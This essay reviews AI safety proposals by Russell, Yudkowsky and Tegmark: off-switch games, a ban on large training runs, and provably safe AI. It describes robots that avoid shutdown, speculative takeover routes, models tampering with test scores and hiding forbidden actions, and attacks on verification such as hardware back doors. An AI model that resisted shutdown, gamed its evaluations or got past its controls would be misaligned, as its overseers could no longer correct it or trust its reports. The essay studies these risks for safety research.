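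Russell's argument is stronger when the possible harm is much larger than the possible benefit. If the bad outcome is worth −1,000 instead of −10, a robot that is 99% sure it is right expects to lose 0.1 by acting and to gain 5.92 by deferring to a human, even though the human still errs one time in five. A very confident robot could therefore keep deferring on the most dangerous decisions, as long as it still gave some weight to the chance of disaster.

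Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also allowed for human error, using a human who mostly slips when little depends on the choice. For a robot whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting becomes:

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π′ measures how steeply the human's chance of approving rises with the value of the action, and Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait when it is more uncertain or when its human is a better judge. A robot with no uncertainty should wait only for a perfectly rational human. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for a human who has to communicate her preferences to the robot. Bell curves and tidy patterns of error are usually unrealistic assumptions, but *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017)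 doesn't need them. It reduces the robot's choice to five statistics for any belief and any kind of human irrationality.

Making the robot as uncertain as possible does not solve the problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an underconfident robot is ineffective, and that it becomes less effective as the number of actions it has to choose from grows.

The theorem also needs several assumptions that Russell had no time to list. The robot must have the human's interests as its objective, its initial beliefs must be sound, and asking the human must have no drawbacks. The human must also choose correctly, although Russell told Carroll that humans do not behave rationally. *Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions under which this kind of robot can be relied on to shut down when it should, and one is that people ask it to shut down only when they have good reason. In the talk, Russell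 called the result a very simple example and a first step, which is a fairer description than "provably beneficial".

### Anderson's questions

Chris Anderson found the idea of programming in ignorance "intuitively really powerful", but asked what would stop a superintelligent robot from reading that knowledge is better than ignorance, shifting its goals and rewriting its own programming. Russell answered that he wanted the robot to learn more about human objectives, and that "it'll only become more certain as it becomes more correct". He said its designers would make it interpret evidence properly, so that it would understand, for example, that books are biased towards kings, princes and elite white men. He did not address the part of the question about a robot rewriting its goals.

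Anderson then asked whether it would be enough to hardwire one law, that the robot must comply if any human tries to switch it off. "Absolutely not," Russell said. Nobody would want a five-year-old on the way to preschool to be able to switch off a moving self-driving car. A robot has to judge how sensible a person is, and be more willing to accept shutdown from a rational person than from one acting randomly or maliciously.

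This robot, in the last row of the table, is right to ignore the child, but the same reasoning would lead it to ignore a competent adult it had misjudged. Both of Russell's answers depend on the robot having an accurate picture of people.

### When the robot is wrong about people

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, tested that dependence a few months after the talk. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the technical framework behind Russell's proposal, now usually called "assistance games".) In Carey's example, there is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign in the robot's model of what the human values. In half of those cases, the robot takes an action worth −50 to the human and ignores an order to shut down, because its faulty model gives the action a good score whatever the human prefers. These cases make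 up 5% of the total and lower the average result by 2.5. The robot can never add more than 2, so the human would do better without it.

Carey then hard-coded the same robot to shut down on command, and the human's expected gain was 0.9. This rule is close to the law that Anderson had suggested. A faulty robot that knows about the switch may find a way to avoid situations in which anyone can use it, but engineers would have to get only one small component right rather than a whole model of human values. Russell's example of the five-year-old is a good objection to a switch that obeys anybody, but not to one that obeys only authorised adults.

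Yudkowsky objected that the robot's uncertainty will run out. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains his argument and prints an exchange between him and Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. Besides acting on a guess or accepting shutdown, the robot can resist shutdown, study people until it has nothing useful left to learn, and then act on its conclusions. A robot that foresees this has a reason to protect itself from the start. In the post's example, an AI has somehow learned to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It does not know the colour, so it asks, and once it learns the answer is red it has no further use for people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had conceded part of this in 2016, noting that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn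 what it needed and only then decide.

Russell replied that a robot could become certain of something so terrible only if its designers had given it initial beliefs that ruled out the truth. He added that if its final idea of human values were slightly wrong, and people got 99.9% of the possible benefit, they would probably still be much better off than they could have made themselves. He also defended having machines learn values by comparing it to writing down a method for finding the square root of an enormous number, which is real progress for someone who cannot work it out in their head.

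Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human values should be much simpler than the values themselves, but he expected that any rule people now know how to state would lead a machine to something far from what people want. The robot can also stop listening while it is still uncertain, if it expects that further evidence will not settle its remaining doubts.

Astral Codex Ten did not pick a winner, and suggested that the two men disagreed about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nothing could correct. Yudkowsky has the stronger case about the off switch, because people need it most when the designers have made a mistake, and Russell's reply assumes that they have not built an AI with such a model. Russell's approach may still be useful for machines that have a lot left to learn, which would keep asking what people want and accepting correction while they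 learned.

Even a robot with no false beliefs may sometimes act without asking people, because it knows things they do not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, gives the example of an assistant that has to delete some files. Only the human knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the assistant knows which of the two its code was written for. Each combination is equally likely. Old code on the old system has a payoff of 3, and new code on the new system has a payoff of 5. New code crashes the old system, for a payoff of −5, while old code on the new system fails gracefully, for a payoff of −1.

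If the assistant always asks before running the code, they average at most 1. If it asks only about new code and runs old code without permission, they average 1.75. Under the best policy, the assistant therefore bypasses the human half the time, even though both are rational and want the same thing. The problem disappears if the assistant can tell the human everything it has observed, but that may be impossible if it observes far more than she could take in. Garber and colleagues also proved that an assistant that already knows everything the human knows never needs to defer to her.

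A small risk of misunderstanding can have the same effect. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adapts an example of Russell's in which a robot, Rob, might book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. A 2% chance of mistaking her yes for a no, or the reverse, lowers the value of asking to about 39.7, so Rob should book without her permission. Neth adds that no practical computer can update its beliefs perfectly in every case, so a robot that knows it might update badly can have good reason to avoid new information.

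### Use and development since

Companies train their leading models in other ways, including on people's ratings of their answers. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), another paper Russell co-wrote, argues that this training can reward a model for fooling the raters and give it little reason to ask what a user meant. In an assistance game, the reward depends on the user's real goal, so the model has no incentive to deceive. But before 2025, researchers had solved such games only in toy settings, with around ten possible goals or fewer.

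Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistant that helps a player build a house in the video game Minecraft. The assistant isn't shown the plan, and there were more than 10^400 possible plans. An assistant trained with a standard learning algorithm barely helped the player, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong and it learned to build little or nothing. Their method predicts the plan and the player's next moves separately, then searches for helpful actions, much as DeepMind's programs search for moves in Go. In simulation, the assistant trained this way built about a quarter of the house and cut the player's actions from 245 to 179. Real players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, against 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. If it built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the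 rest.

The study also bears on the worry about wrong models of human choice. Simulated players that acted almost optimally predicted real people's behavior poorly and built much faster than they did. The researchers got better results by combining imitation of real players with planning. These results are encouraging for a game with a clear plan to copy, but the study did not test whether a powerful system would let people switch it off. Laidlaw and colleagues only sketched how the method might work for language models.

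Theorists have continued to develop the approach. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of an assistance game, in which the human sends a shutdown command along with her preferences. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) identified a class of games that a robot can solve exactly, because the human's first move can reveal the goal. They tested their method on a simple block-building task. They note that computing the best strategy as the game goes on is generally intractable.

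*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant, based on a language model, that comes closer to Russell's robot. It lists what the user might mean, estimates how much an answer would improve its work, and asks a question only if the improvement is worth the trouble. On a household planning task with simulated users, it satisfied 56% to 59% of their preferences, compared with 44% for a model specially trained to ask questions, and it needed only about a fifth as many questions. When users could easily correct a mistake afterwards, it often decided not to ask.

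Ordinary language models are less likely to check. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models can recognise an ambiguous question but rarely ask what the user meant, and ask even less often when they have retrieved documents to work from. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models asked fewer clarifying questions the more effort they put into a request.

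## Yudkowsky: ban large training runs by international agreement

In 2023 Yudkowsky told TED's main conference that nobody had a workable plan for designing machines to be safe, and he asked governments to stop the largest AI projects. Russell had told the same conference in 2017 that people could design safe machines. According to MediaPost, Anderson told the audience that TED had invited Yudkowsky only days before, to add an even more urgent voice to the discussion. Yudkowsky spoke for six minutes, without slides. The next speaker, Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI, argued for nearly the opposite policy. According to Axios, Wang wanted the United States and its allies to put AI to military use faster than their adversaries.

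Yudkowsky introduced himself as more or less the founder of alignment research. He said he had tried to start the work early so that people would be in less of a rush later, and that he considered himself to have failed.

### From opaque systems to extinction

Yudkowsky's argument starts from the claim that nobody understands how modern AI systems work, yet companies will at some point build one smarter than humanity. He said nobody could calculate when.

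He then put the burden of proof on the optimists. He said people had proposed too many ways for things to go well for him to refute them all, even in a 20-minute talk with months to prepare. But none of these hopes had both persuaded people widely and survived sceptical examination, he said, and nobody had an engineering plan detailed enough for him to criticise. He knew Russell's proposal well because he had already argued with Russell about it.

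Yudkowsky next claimed that training a model on ratings of its answers, whether from people or from other AI systems, does not produce a mind that will keep behaving well once it is smarter than its trainers. He had no time to explain why, but the basic difficulty is that the ratings cannot distinguish a model whose goal is to help people from one whose goal is only to win their approval. The two will give much the same answers as long as the raters can check them, and the difference appears only when the model can do things that the raters cannot judge.

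Yudkowsky said listeners needed only to expect trouble on "the first really serious, really critical try", not to accept his predictions of particular disasters. He argued that an AI smart enough to be truly dangerous will differ in important ways from the weaker ones on which people tested their safety methods, so methods that always worked before may fail. In most of science, researchers can learn from such a failure and try again, but he said that in this case everyone would already be dead. He predicted that people would face something smarter than themselves that wanted nothing they would recognise as valuable, and that it would kill them quickly and reliably.

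Yudkowsky expected people to solve the problem if they had unlimited time and retries. *AGI Ruin*, the list of dangers he recommended to his audience, says the same and gives an example from the history of neural networks. For decades, most networks passed their signals through a complicated S-shaped function called a sigmoid, which worked badly in networks with many layers. Researchers eventually found that max(x, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged, works much better. There may also be a simple and reliable way to align a superintelligence, but Yudkowsky expects people to make their first critical try with a more complicated and less reliable method, as they did with sigmoids.

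Yudkowsky used Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, to explain why he could not describe the disaster in advance. He could predict that Stockfish would beat a member of the audience, but not how, because anyone who could predict its moves could play equally well. He expected a superintelligence to win by means that people had not thought of, rather than with "marching robot armies".

The chess analogy is a good answer to anyone who refuses to worry without a detailed story. But a chess game starts with equal forces, and a strong player who begins with an extra queen can beat Stockfish. In a conflict with an AI, humanity would start with control of the factories, the power stations and the armies. The analogy supports Yudkowsky's conclusion only if superior intelligence can overcome that disadvantage, or if people have already handed much of what they control to machines.

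### A ban backed by force

Yudkowsky said he had no realistic plan. His "best bad take" was an international coalition that would ban large AI training runs. To make the ban effective everywhere, the coalition would track all sales of GPUs, the chips used to train large models, and monitor all data centres. It would also have to be willing to risk "a shooting conflict between nations" to destroy an unmonitored data centre in a country that had not signed.

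Yudkowsky thought the six months proposed in the pause letter were far too short to close the gap. He did not ask anybody to withdraw existing models. He also did not expect governments to adopt his proposal: "I say this expecting that we all just die." He gave the warning anyway because he did not think it was his place to decide for humanity that it would choose to die. His one hopeful remark was a report that people outside the technology industry were grasping the danger faster than people inside it.

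In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which makes the same case at length. According to *More Was Possible*, Collier's review for the magazine Asterisk, they would make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring. The talk gave no such number. The largest training runs use tens of thousands of GPUs.

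### Anderson's three questions

Anderson asked for one or two ways an AI could get from the internet to control of real-world resources. Yudkowsky first explained why any answer would fall short. If somebody sent the design of an air conditioner back to the 11th century, people might manage to build it but would still be surprised by the cold air, because they did not know the law relating temperature and pressure. He then suggested that an AI might exploit the human brain, which is also poorly understood, by designing a virus that gives people a cold and afterwards makes them easier to persuade. It might also go beyond biology and use machines with stronger chemical bonds, which could do more than proteins, since proteins hold their shape through weak forces. He mentioned design work on artificial red blood cells, made with tiny sapphire vessels, that could carry a hundred times as much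 oxygen as natural ones.

These examples probably did little to persuade sceptics, because each depends on technology that does not exist and Yudkowsky himself said the real method would be something else.

Anderson then asked why an AI would want to do any of this, since it would have no envy or anger. Yudkowsky answered that almost any strange goal left behind by training would lead it to do so. He gave the example of an AI that wants to make tiny molecular squiggles and never has enough of them, much as people might always want more galaxies full of happy lives. Such an AI would keep needing more material. He said it might kill everyone as a side effect, or by using up the Earth's chemical energy, or to prevent people from building a rival superintelligence.

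The machines in Bostrom's TED talk each had a single goal. Yudkowsky's answer does not require that, because he said the squiggles could be one of the things the AI wants, as long as that desire never runs out. This matters because language models plainly do not pursue a single goal. But an endless desire explains only why the AI would keep taking more. Thorstad's reason for not robbing a bank also applies here, since something else the AI cares about might stop it from taking what people need to live. To rule that out, Yudkowsky must rely on his earlier claim that training will leave the AI with no concern for people.

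Anderson's last question was whether anything would be justified to prevent such an outcome. He said some people in AI feared that Yudkowsky himself could become a destructive figure. "I don't think that 'anything' works," Yudkowsky replied. He said that stopping AI would take governments and international agreements, and that such agreements ultimately tend to rest on force. He had not proposed that individuals use violence, and his decisive argument against it was the practical one that it would fail. A listener worried about extremists might have wanted a moral argument too.

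His remark about force is too broad, since countries mostly keep trade and climate agreements to preserve future cooperation. But it places his proposal closer to ordinary arms control than the phrase about a shooting conflict suggests. Transformer's *Book Review* advised Yudkowsky and Soares to point out that force implicitly backs all international agreements, rather than just talk about bombing data centres. Yudkowsky had told Anderson nearly the same thing two years earlier.

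### Only one critical try

The claim about a single critical try has drawn more careful criticism than anything else in the talk. Yudkowsky defended it again in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026; "ASI" means artificial superintelligence), and a reader responded by collecting the best-known objections. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had complained that Yudkowsky often confuses the claim that people must succeed on the first critical try with the claim that they can learn nothing from experiments before it. Another researcher, Sam Marks, had added that AIs may start trying to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give researchers some chances to improve their methods.

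The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the idea more precise in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024). He places the first critical try at the moment when AIs could kill or disempower all humans if they chose to. From then on, people's safety depends on what the AIs want rather than on limits to what the AIs can do. Carlsmith thinks people might prevent any single AI from reaching that position by keeping power widely spread and defences strong. He is less confident about groups of AIs, because people may need some powerful AIs to restrain others, and the two groups could join forces.

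Carlsmith also notes that success on the first critical try would not end the danger, because somebody might then build a more powerful AI. If each new generation brought an independent 5% chance of catastrophe, the chance of surviving 20 generations would be 0.95^20, or about 36%.

Humans sometimes get difficult things right the first time. Carlsmith's example is the Moon landing, which worked because engineers had learned enough in similar but less dangerous conditions. In his essay, Yudkowsky answers with missions that failed despite such preparation. NASA had flown earlier probes and knew the relevant physics when it launched the Mars Observer in 1992. It lost contact with the probe three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit, probably because fuel vapours had leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. No test on Earth had reproduced 11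 months in zero gravity.

His other space example, the Viking 1 lander, is closer to the worry about AI. Engineers designed the lander to accept software updates by radio so that they could repair faults from Earth. In 1982 an update meant to protect its battery overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, and the lander could receive no more updates. A method of correction can itself break, as Carey's example of a robot with a typing error in its model of human values also showed.

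These cases show that knowledge and testing may not be enough, but not how often they fall short. By the time of that update, Viking 1 had worked on Mars for six years. Yudkowsky's third example, France's defeat in 1940 despite the Maginot Line fortifications, has a similar weakness. As one reader pointed out, Germany also had only one try, and its plan worked. Having only one try makes failure permanent, but it doesn't make failure likely. Yudkowsky's better argument is that NASA's engineers attempt only missions that should work according to established science, whereas AI companies have no comparable theory of the minds they are building.

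The 2025 book states the claim as "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test." It reached number eight on the Apple Books nonfiction chart, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and it divided even reviewers who take AI risk seriously. Mowshowitz recommended it, while Transformer's reviewer thought its flaws undermined an important message. A common complaint was that it treats open questions as settled, which is the theme of Kraus's (2025) Lawfare review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

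Collier, who also worries about superintelligence, argued that the "one shot" depends on a sudden jump in ability, an assumption the book hardly defends. If AI improves continuously, even quite fast, each system resembles the one before it, and people get more than one chance to learn. She pointed out that Yudkowsky, like Bostrom at TED, had expected AI to spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of a genius, but it had spent plenty of time there. Safety training had also improved. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot had behaved like a jealous lover towards a journalist, but by 2025 ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users and such open hostility was extremely rare. She conceded that the methods behind this improvement might not work on much more capable systems.

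Yudkowsky replied that his argument does not need a sudden jump. Rob Bensinger explained why with an analogy in *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which answers a critical review by the philosopher Will MacAskill. A ruler feels safe from a coup because he gives his general only one new soldier a day. The army grows smoothly, but one day the general becomes able to win, and his good behaviour up to then is poor evidence of what he will do next. Even if the ruler could read the general's mind and train him to stop thinking about coups while he was weak, the ruler would still have to hope that the training lasted once the general was strong.

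This seems to me a good answer to Collier's claim that gradual progress removes the problem. But gradual progress does help if the general is impatient, and today's models don't wait for an opportunity they can be sure of. METR caught o3 tampering with its test scores, and *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) lists cyberattacks on real systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions among the recent misbehaviour of Anthropic's Claude and other models. Marks was right that bad behaviour would appear early enough to study. Nobody knows whether more capable models will be as careless, or whether punishing the failures people notice will teach models to avoid notice.

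Both sides therefore accept that there will probably be a first critical try and that people can learn something beforehand. They disagree about whether what people learn will be enough. Bensinger describes present research as relevant but insufficient. MacAskill asked how anyone could be so confident that it is insufficient, when researchers may also gain extra time and get help from AIs. He puts the risk of an AI takeover between 1% and 40% and wants to try many partial remedies at once.

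Yudkowsky has not answered MacAskill's question well enough to justify telling an audience that "we are all going to die" if companies continue. *I enjoyed most of IABIED* finds a similar problem in the book, which sometimes claims that everyone dies if anyone builds a superintelligence with today's techniques and sometimes omits the condition about techniques. But a ban can be worth considering even if it isn't certain that everyone would die without one. Bensinger says nobody would put their family on a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing, and one in ten is well within MacAskill's range.

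### Whether anybody understands the systems

In the discussion of Yudkowsky's 2026 essay, one participant put much of their remaining hope in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. If researchers could see in time that a plan was going wrong, a critical failure would become an ordinary one. Much therefore depends on whether it is still true that "nobody understands how modern AI systems do what they do".

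One reason for believing it was that the parts of a network seemed to have no clear meaning. A neural network contains many small units called neurons that respond more or less strongly to a given input. In the image model InceptionV1, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers concluded that networks save space by storing unrelated concepts in the same neurons, which is called superposition. Many of them stopped trying to interpret neurons directly and trained a second model to separate the concepts stored in the first.

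Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had long been pessimistic himself, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026 that the field had misread this evidence. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he now thinks the neuron detected a V shape that cats and cars share. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 had been easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after later design improvements, with the same training data and model size. He believes researchers can now understand most neurons even in language models with trillions of parameters, though he calls his essay a working hypothesis.

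Two studies in November tested parts of this picture on language models. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that a model needs only a few of its neurons at a time. They used a model that sends each piece of text to selected specialised subnetworks. When they left on only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in those subnetworks, the model's prediction error rose by 2.9%.

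In the other study, Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates a neuron and what it adds to a model's output. One neuron was active for questions about two seemingly unrelated topics, a password-cracking program and the Gospels, but in both cases it added the word "John", for the program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a single fact wrong, although those neurons mostly represent related ideas.

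So Yudkowsky's phrase "inscrutable matrices" is less accurate than it was in 2023. But understanding a model's parts is not enough to understand the whole model, and larger models use more parts. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with the same 2.9% limit on added error. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needed 37.9% of its neurons for each piece of text and the largest needed only 21.5%, but that was about twenty times as many neurons.

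Other specialists doubt that Cammarata's essay changes much. Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure may be compatible with Cammarata's optimism about neurons, because someone could label almost every neuron in a model and still not know how millions of them together produce a decision.

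Yudkowsky's argument depends on that larger kind of understanding. To trust a superintelligence, people would have to know what it wants and how it would act once nobody could stop it, and none of these studies shows either. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully understanding networks to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people learn less by reading it. The team now investigates what Claude was "thinking" when it attacked real computer systems, but those investigations began after the attacks.

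## Tegmark in 2023: use only AI tools that come with a proof of safety

Six months after Yudkowsky called for an international ban, Tegmark told the TED AI conference that people could use very powerful AI without having to trust it. Tegmark opened by admitting that events had gone worse than he predicted in an earlier TED talk. He then proposed that people have a powerful AI write the tools they need, and use only those that come with a mathematical proof of safety. The proof would hold regardless of that AI's goals. The plan therefore tries to avoid having to give a superintelligence good goals, a problem that Yudkowsky thought nobody was close to solving.

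AI companies test their models for dangerous behaviour before releasing them. Tegmark thought this far too little protection against a superintelligence, or against a person using one. Tests can reveal faults but cannot show that none remain, and a clever enough adversary will look for the ones the testers missed. That December he gave a shorter talk on the same plan, *Provably Safe AI* (2023). He said guardrails try to prevent harm, but against such an adversary "trying is not enough". He wanted to make it impossible for anyone to hack the nuclear codes or create a designer pandemic.

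Tegmark also told the TED audience that many of the benefits of AI do not require superintelligence, so people could pause the race towards it and keep developing useful tools. Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024) reports that a year later he compared AI to biotechnology. He said nobody believes that society must leave biotechnology unregulated, and allow human cloning, to have vaccines. He thought it just as false that people must accept unregulated AGI to have useful AI. The comparison is imperfect, because Tegmark's plan relies on a very powerful AI to write the tools, while a vaccine company does not need a cloning laboratory.

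### How people could trust a tool they cannot read

Tegmark had set out the details with the AI researcher Steve Omohundro in *Provably safe systems* (2023), which appeared six weeks before the TED talk. Someone who wants a tool first writes a specification, an exact statement of what the tool must and must not do. A powerful AI then writes the tool, along with a proof that the tool meets the specification. A short program written by people checks the proof, and if the proof fails, nobody runs the tool. Computer scientists have proved things about code in this way, called formal verification, for decades, but it is slow work. People have written a whole operating-system core, seL4, with proofs of its properties, an effort Tegmark and Omohundro call "gargantuan".

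Both the tool and the proof may be far too long for anyone to read, but the plan can still work because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Similarly, a person looking for two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to make 7,387 could try dividing by 2, 3, 5 and each later prime, and would succeed on the 23rd attempt. Anyone given the answer, 83 × 89, can check it with one multiplication.

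A formal proof is a string of symbols in which every line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Even with only two symbols, there are 2^100 possible strings of length 100, or about 10^30, so nobody could find a proof by trying them all. A checker reads only one string, and doubling the string's length only doubles the work. The checker for Metamath, a formal language that can express all of mainstream mathematics, is about 300 lines of Python. The search becomes much easier if a proof splits into parts, because two separate searches for 50-symbol proofs cover 2^50 + 2^50 strings, or about 2 × 10^15.

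The user still has to understand the specification and trust both the checker and the computer that runs it. But an AI gains nothing by lying in a proof, because a correct checker rejects any false proof.

### Learning to add

As an example, Tegmark described a recurrent neural network that he and a colleague, Ziming Liu, trained to add binary numbers. Such a network reads its input one piece at a time and keeps a memory of what came before. The network learned to add correctly, but nobody could see how. An automatic tool then analyzed it and produced a Python program that followed the same procedure, going through the digits, adding each pair and sometimes carrying a 1. The researchers put the program into Dafny, a language for verifying code, and proved that it adds any two numbers correctly.

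Testing could never establish this. There are about 3.4 × 10^38 pairs of 64-digit binary numbers, and then there are all the longer ones. A proof can cover every case by showing that no single step goes wrong. Suppose the program has dealt with the last k digits of both numbers. Let A and B be the values of those digits, S the value of the digits written so far, and c the carry, which is 0 or 1. The claim to prove is:

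S + c · 2^k = A + B

The claim holds at the start, when everything is 0. At the next position, the program adds the new digits, a and b, to the carry c. It writes a digit s and keeps a new carry c′, chosen so that a + b + c = s + 2c′. Multiplying this equation by 2^k and adding S to both sides shows that the claim still holds with one more digit. So it holds after the last digit, however many digits there are.

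Tegmark proposed moving what a neural network has learned into ordinary software and verifying that software instead of the network itself. He argued that networks excel at learning a procedure but have no special advantage in carrying it out, and that ordinary software is easier to verify. Mayer (2023), in *Thoughts on Max Tegmark's AI verification*, describes the scheme on the TED slides, in which one AI learns the task and an "AI neuroscientist" extracts what it learned.

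Tegmark called addition a toy example, and it is a very easy case. Everyone agrees on what a correct sum is, and the procedure fits into a few lines. People don't agree in the same way on what makes a good translation of a poem, and a program that produced one would be much longer.

### Machines that run only proved code

Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware that will not run unproved programs, because a proof protects nobody if people can run programs without one. They build on proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula proposed in his 1998 thesis. The software comes with a proof that it meets certain rules, and the computer checks the proof before running the software. Under their plan, chips for powerful AI would run only software with such a proof. Drones, DNA synthesisers and factories would have similar locks that opened only for an action that provably met the rules.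 Tegmark and Omohundro call these locks provable contracts.

They describe how this might stop a terrorist group from releasing a deadly virus. The AI that designs molecules would not design the virus, the chips would not run an uncertified AI that might, the DNA synthesizer would not make the sequence, and the drones would not take off to spread it. The same hardware could stop an AI from running after an expiry date or outside a permitted area. It could also require a steady supply of digital tokens, so a regulator could shut an AI down by withholding them.

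The paper's subtitle calls this the only path to controllable AGI. The argument starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Tegmark and Omohundro reason that, because a computer has a finite number of states, a safety property that has no proof can be violated, and a powerful AGI may find out how. But the theorem does not limit the length of the proof or help anyone find it, so a system can be safe even though nobody has proved it. They answer that people would then have to rely on evidence, which a superintelligent adversary could fake. That is a good reason to want a proof, but it does not show that every other approach must fail.

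The plan also has a timing problem. Turning a network's knowledge into verified code may take a machine as capable as AGI, and Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge the concern that this may be too late. People would have to run that machine before they had proved anything about it. Verified hardware would help with the bugs that Bostrom feared a superintelligence might use to escape, but people would need that hardware before they could safely use the AI that was supposed to help design it.

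### What counts as harm

Nobody knows how to write "causes no harm" as a formal specification. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson illustrated the difficulty with DNA synthesis. Proving that a new virus is harmless would require predicting its effects on a human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used program for testing software, said in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such a proof would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

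Tegmark and Omohundro reply that people can start with properties that are easy to specify. One is that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, and a proof of that would help stop criminals from stealing a powerful AI. As an example of weak security, they note that for 15 years the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was 00000000. A commenter on Dickson's essay defended the DNA proposal in the same way, arguing that a synthesiser could come with a proof that it cannot make certain pathogens, and that this would not require simulating a human body.

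Narrow proofs like these would be well worth having. But a list of known pathogens does not include new ones, and Tegmark demanded proof to guard against an adversary clever enough to invent one. The 2023 paper did ask for more than narrow proofs. Its molecule-designing AI would make only designs that were "provably safe for humans", so Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds were criticising something that Tegmark and Omohundro had proposed.

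The same difficulty arises with software alone. To prove that a program resists attack, engineers need an exact description of the program and of what attackers can do to it. To prove that it will never damage anything else, they would also need a description of every system it might reach, including any undiscovered faults.

Hatfield-Dodds also doubted that tools would remain tools. Someone can turn a general-purpose tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action a robot should take next and having a few lines of code carry out the answer. A verified adding program can't be used this way because it cannot answer the question, but many of the most useful tools could. He also expected machine learning to keep outperforming hand-written software at the tasks it does best. If so, companies would have a strong incentive to use unverified systems unless the law or the hardware stopped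 them.

### Proofs about code and the physical world

A proof about a program applies to a mathematical description of it, and a real computer may not match the description. Mayer imagines a program with a valid proof that it will switch itself off within a day. It keeps running because it has turned itself into a different program, perhaps by exploiting a bug in the Linux operating system. The flaw may also be in the chip. Tegmark and Omohundro mention an attack in which someone hides an extra capacitor in a chip, and a rare instruction charges it a little at a time until it opens a back door.

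Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to make sure that the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs. They proved nothing about the transistors or the landing. About half of all Mars missions had failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to 40%. Perfect software would not have stopped the leak that probably destroyed the Mars Observer.

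Dickson added that even with a perfect proof about a machine, the owner must still check that the proof describes the machine in front of them, with no manufacturing defects or secret additions. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect the machine at all.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not ask for a proof either. If Anyone Builds It's *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* answers "No", on the grounds that a proof may not apply to what an AI really does if people are wrong about how the world works. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who feared that a proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physicists revised their theories. This worry is less serious than the others, because the physics of computer chips is well established and a proof is more likely to leave out a hardware component, such as a capacitor, than a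 law of nature.

Supporters of the approach have since made its assumptions more explicit. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader family of methods, and Tegmark, Omohundro and Russell were among the 17 people who wrote it. Engineers would write a model of the world and a specification, then prove that the AI meets the specification if the model is accurate. Hatfield-Dodds objected that this only moves the problem, because somebody must still show that the model matches reality. He is right, though a written model at least gives critics something definite to test.

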